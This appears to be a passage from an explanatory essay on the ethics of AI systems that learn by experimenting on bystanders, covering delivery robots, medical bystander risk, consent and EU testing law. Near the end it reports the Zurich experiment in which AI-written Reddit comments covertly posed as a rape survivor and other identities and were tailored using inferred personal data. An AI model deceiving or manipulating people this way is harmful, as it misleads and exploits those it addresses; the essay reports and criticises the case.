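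A designer who can't find out what people want can instead preserve their control over events, the aim that Yang and colleagues added to their assistant's reward. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe research by Du and colleagues (2020) in which an assistant with this aim sometimes helped a person more than assistants that tried to infer the person's goal. Similarly, a delivery robot could leave the woman a clear way out in every direction without knowing where she is going.

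### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Even an operator that knew exactly how every pedestrian behaves could not tell from that alone whose loss was larger, because only the product bL in the formula above affects what people do. Two women who each step aside 88 per cent of the time both have a bL of 2. One may lose 2 points by staying put and respond reliably (b = 1). The other may lose 20 points but respond less reliably (b = 0.1) because she walks with difficulty. A robot that assumed b = 1 for both would underestimate the second woman's loss by a factor of ten.

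The difficulty doesn't depend on this formula. If all of a person's values were ten times as large, the best option would still be the best, so someone who always chose it would behave the same way. Her choices can show that she minds a collision more than a delay, but not that she minds a collision more than somebody else does. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem.

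A designer could rescale everyone's values so that each person's worst outcome counts as −1. In the example of the robot that parks across a dropped kerb, the walker lost 1 point and the wheelchair user lost 20. If these were their worst outcomes, both losses would count as 1, hiding the fact that the wheelchair user loses far more. For software, the scale is arbitrary even before rescaling. One company could give its robot 10 points per parcel and another could give its robot 1,000, and a learner that used these numbers without adjusting them would give the second robot a hundred times as much consideration.

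Limits on physical harm avoid part of the problem. A filter can enforce a limit on the energy of a contact without an estimate of whether one person minds pain more than another, or of how many deliveries would justify a bruise. Such comparisons are still needed when two limits conflict, for example if a robot can avoid a cyclist only by moving towards a pedestrian. Whoever set the limits also had to weigh harm against speed, because stricter limits would have slowed deliveries. And many losses are hard to express in physical units. Fear has no agreed unit, and although a delay can be measured in seconds, ten seconds matter more to someone running for a bus.

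Better knowledge of people's wishes can also be dangerous. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that someone could set the weights so that the learner deliberately harms others.

### A low cost is not permission

Even if the operator solved all these problems and found that its trials did each pedestrian almost no harm, the pedestrians would still not have agreed to take part. If a man borrows his neighbour's bicycle without asking and returns it undamaged, the neighbour can reasonably object, even though the borrowing did no measurable harm. A cost function normally measures what happens to people, not whether they had a say in it. A pedestrian can't decline a road test she doesn't know about, and even if she does know, she may have no other way home.

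In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) raised ethical questions about AI systems that experiment automatically: how people should design them, how they affect users, and why some common safeguards do not work well on them. They considered these questions urgent because such systems could operate in transport and healthcare, which large populations depend on.

Consent works poorly as a safeguard for automatic experiments. In an ordinary trial, a researcher can describe two treatments and ask a volunteer to agree to receive either. An exploring robot picks its next trial moments before carrying it out, so people cannot approve a list of trials in advance. At most, they could agree to a range of actions, such as any manoeuvre below walking pace.

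Engineers may not think of such tests as experiments on people. *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016) argues that the tests are experiments on people, even when the only aim is to improve a technical system, because they systematically vary what users experience.

In their presentation, Bird and colleagues listed three aims from research ethics: protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to users, and distributing risk fairly. The first two mention only users, so bystanders have a clear place only in the third. The aims come from the Belmont Report, a 1970s statement of US research ethics. According to Kimmelman's *Beyond Human Subjects* (2012), the commission that wrote it reportedly also considered a principle of minimising harm to others, but dropped it to simplify the message.

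### How medical research treats bystanders

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A volunteer in a vaccine trial may infect his family, and a nurse may prick herself with a needle that contains a modified virus. Kimmelman, a bioethicist who has written about these "bystander risks" since 2005, treats them as externalities of a private arrangement between researcher and volunteer.

According to Steel, US research rules set no specific limit on risks to bystanders and do not require their consent. In UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, the bioethicist Seema Shah says that "no one is on the hook", because ethics boards have a duty to protect only the volunteers. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* found that some guidelines and studies hardly consider bystanders, while others give them more protection than volunteers get.

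Researchers can reduce the risk to bystanders, often by asking more of the volunteers. When researchers deliberately infect healthy people to test a vaccine, they may keep the volunteers in hotel rooms while infectious, or hold the trial where no local mosquito can carry the disease. A delivery company could likewise explore slowly, or at four in the morning, so that the company bore most of the inconvenience.

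Designers can also cap the risk to bystanders. Shah chaired a panel on a proposed trial that would have infected volunteers with the Zika virus. The panel concluded that risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to near zero, because third parties generally can't know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* found that every guideline it examined similarly lets researchers include participants without their consent only when the risk is minimal. A person who never enrolled seems to have at least as strong a claim to that limit.

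Another test is whether the social value of the research justifies the risk. The Zika panel advised against holding the trial at that time. Panel members explained in an article for The Hastings Center that it was unclear whether the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk to volunteers and bystanders. By this test, a robot learning to carry blood to hospitals could justify more risk than one learning to deliver parcels two minutes faster.

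Kimmelman also suggests making those who run the research bear the losses it causes to others. A company can pay for a broken wrist, but it can't easily find and pay 5,000 people who each lost ten seconds, although together they lost almost 14 hours. It could instead pay the city a fee for every mile of testing, though no payment would make up for a death.

Someone independent has to judge whether these measures are enough. Shah, Kimmelman and their co-authors propose that funding agencies look for studies that pose a substantial risk to bystanders who can't protect themselves, where the risks are contentious and the study's social value is uncertain. A group of outside experts would then publish an opinion on each study. A city could use a similar system for robot trials.

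### The case against asking everyone

Steel argues that a right to refuse every risk would make research impossible. Almost any clinical trial affects outsiders, even if only by making it harder to park nearby, so a single objector could stop it. People also impose small risks on one another every day. A driver creates a tiny risk of death for each pedestrian she passes, and nobody thinks she should ask their permission first. In Steel's example, driving slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour could both refuse, the driver would have no permissible choice.

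Refusing to experiment can also lead to deaths. Road crashes kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. If automated cars would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying their widespread use by a year would result in over 3,500 more deaths. Cancelling the Cambodian trial may also have led to avoidable deaths, because later trials showed that the drug could prevent HIV infection.

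These are good reasons not to give every pedestrian a veto, but they don't justify every experiment. Exploration can add a risk that ordinary driving doesn't. If the best-known route has one chance in ten million of injuring a pedestrian and the trial route has three, she bears an extra risk of two in ten million so that the company can learn. The argument about saving lives also depends on whether simulation, a closed track or volunteers could provide the same information, and it has little force when the aim is to deliver parcels faster.

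Steel concludes that communities, rather than individuals, should decide, and that they usually do so through elected governments. Researchers who obey the laws of a legitimate state therefore already have the community's permission. Where a government doesn't represent a group, Steel compares the group to an unconscious patient with no relatives. Doctors sometimes wait for such a patient to wake up, but they treat an urgent injury at once if almost anybody would want them to. Similarly, researchers might go ahead with a study of roof coatings that keep houses cool, since hardly anyone wants to suffer from the heat.

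On this view, the CIRCLES team did not have to ask every driver on Interstate 24 for consent before testing its cruise controllers. The risk was also probably close to that of following a cautious human driver. But public notice of the test dates would let drivers who object take another road, and a panel of regular commuters could tell a team like this which effects to measure, such as sudden braking.

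### What the law requires

If obeying the law counts as having the community's permission, then how the law treats bystanders matters. The EU's AI Act lets companies test "high-risk" AI systems, including those for hiring and policing, in real conditions before selling them. An amendment extended the testing rules to more products, such as medical devices, from August 2026.

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company must send a national authority a plan for its test, which may last six months and be extended for six more. If national law allows approval by silence, the plan counts as approved when the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. This weakens Steel's argument, because an authority that never reads a plan has not really made a decision for the community.

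The Act also requires informed consent, but only from "subjects". *Article 61* (2024) requires the company to tell them about the aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. The Act defines a subject as a person "who participates in testing in real-world conditions". A pedestrian who happens to pass a robot does not participate in the ordinary sense, so the duty to obtain consent very probably doesn't cover her. If it did, most tests on public streets would be impossible. She has to rely on other protections, such as the company's liability for any damage it causes.

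Cars and aircraft come under *Article 60a*, which the EU added in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Member states may allow real-world tests of these products if they first adopt a framework for the tests. The company and the authority must agree on a plan, and the framework must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. This wording is broad enough to include pedestrians, but each country has to work out what it means for them. The article also carries over the duty to get subjects' consent, with the same gap. A delivery robot may not come under Article 60 either, because it is probably machinery, and machinery is now subject only to its own sector's safety rules, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*.

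In California, a company needs a permit and at least $5 million in insurance or similar cover to test automated vehicles on public roads. It must also notify local authorities before it tests without a driver, but it does not need consent from the people its cars will pass.

### Harm without physical risk

Safety rules can also miss harms that cause no physical injury. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* discusses wearable sensors that record people near a volunteer. These people don't meet the legal definition of a research subject, so an ethics board may not consider their rights. One participant worried that a location tracker could create legal risks for undocumented immigrants who travelled with the wearer. A delivery robot's cameras could create similar risks even if the robot never touched anyone.

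Online experiments raise the same problem. Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, note that companies don't have to meet research institutions' standards for review and consent, and rarely put their tests through an ethics review. But an ethics review doesn't guarantee consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI-written comments could change people's minds on Reddit, a discussion site. They had consulted their university's ethics committee but did not tell the users about the experiment.

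The researchers chose r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that an AI had written them, which the forum's rules forbid. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another AI model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their earlier posts, so that the argument could suit them.

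The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and made it public in April 2025. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. According to the moderators, the university judged the risks minimal. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

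The researchers planned this experiment, but a learner rewarded for changing minds could run similar tests continuously. A designer could forbid the learner from inventing an identity or guessing a user's ethnicity. Those rules would not have satisfied users who objected to being experimented on without their knowledge, however harmless the comments. The researchers could have met that objection by asking for volunteers and replying only to their posts, although the volunteers would then have known that some replies might come from an AI. A robot on a street can't limit its trials to volunteers unless the operator closes the street to everyone else.
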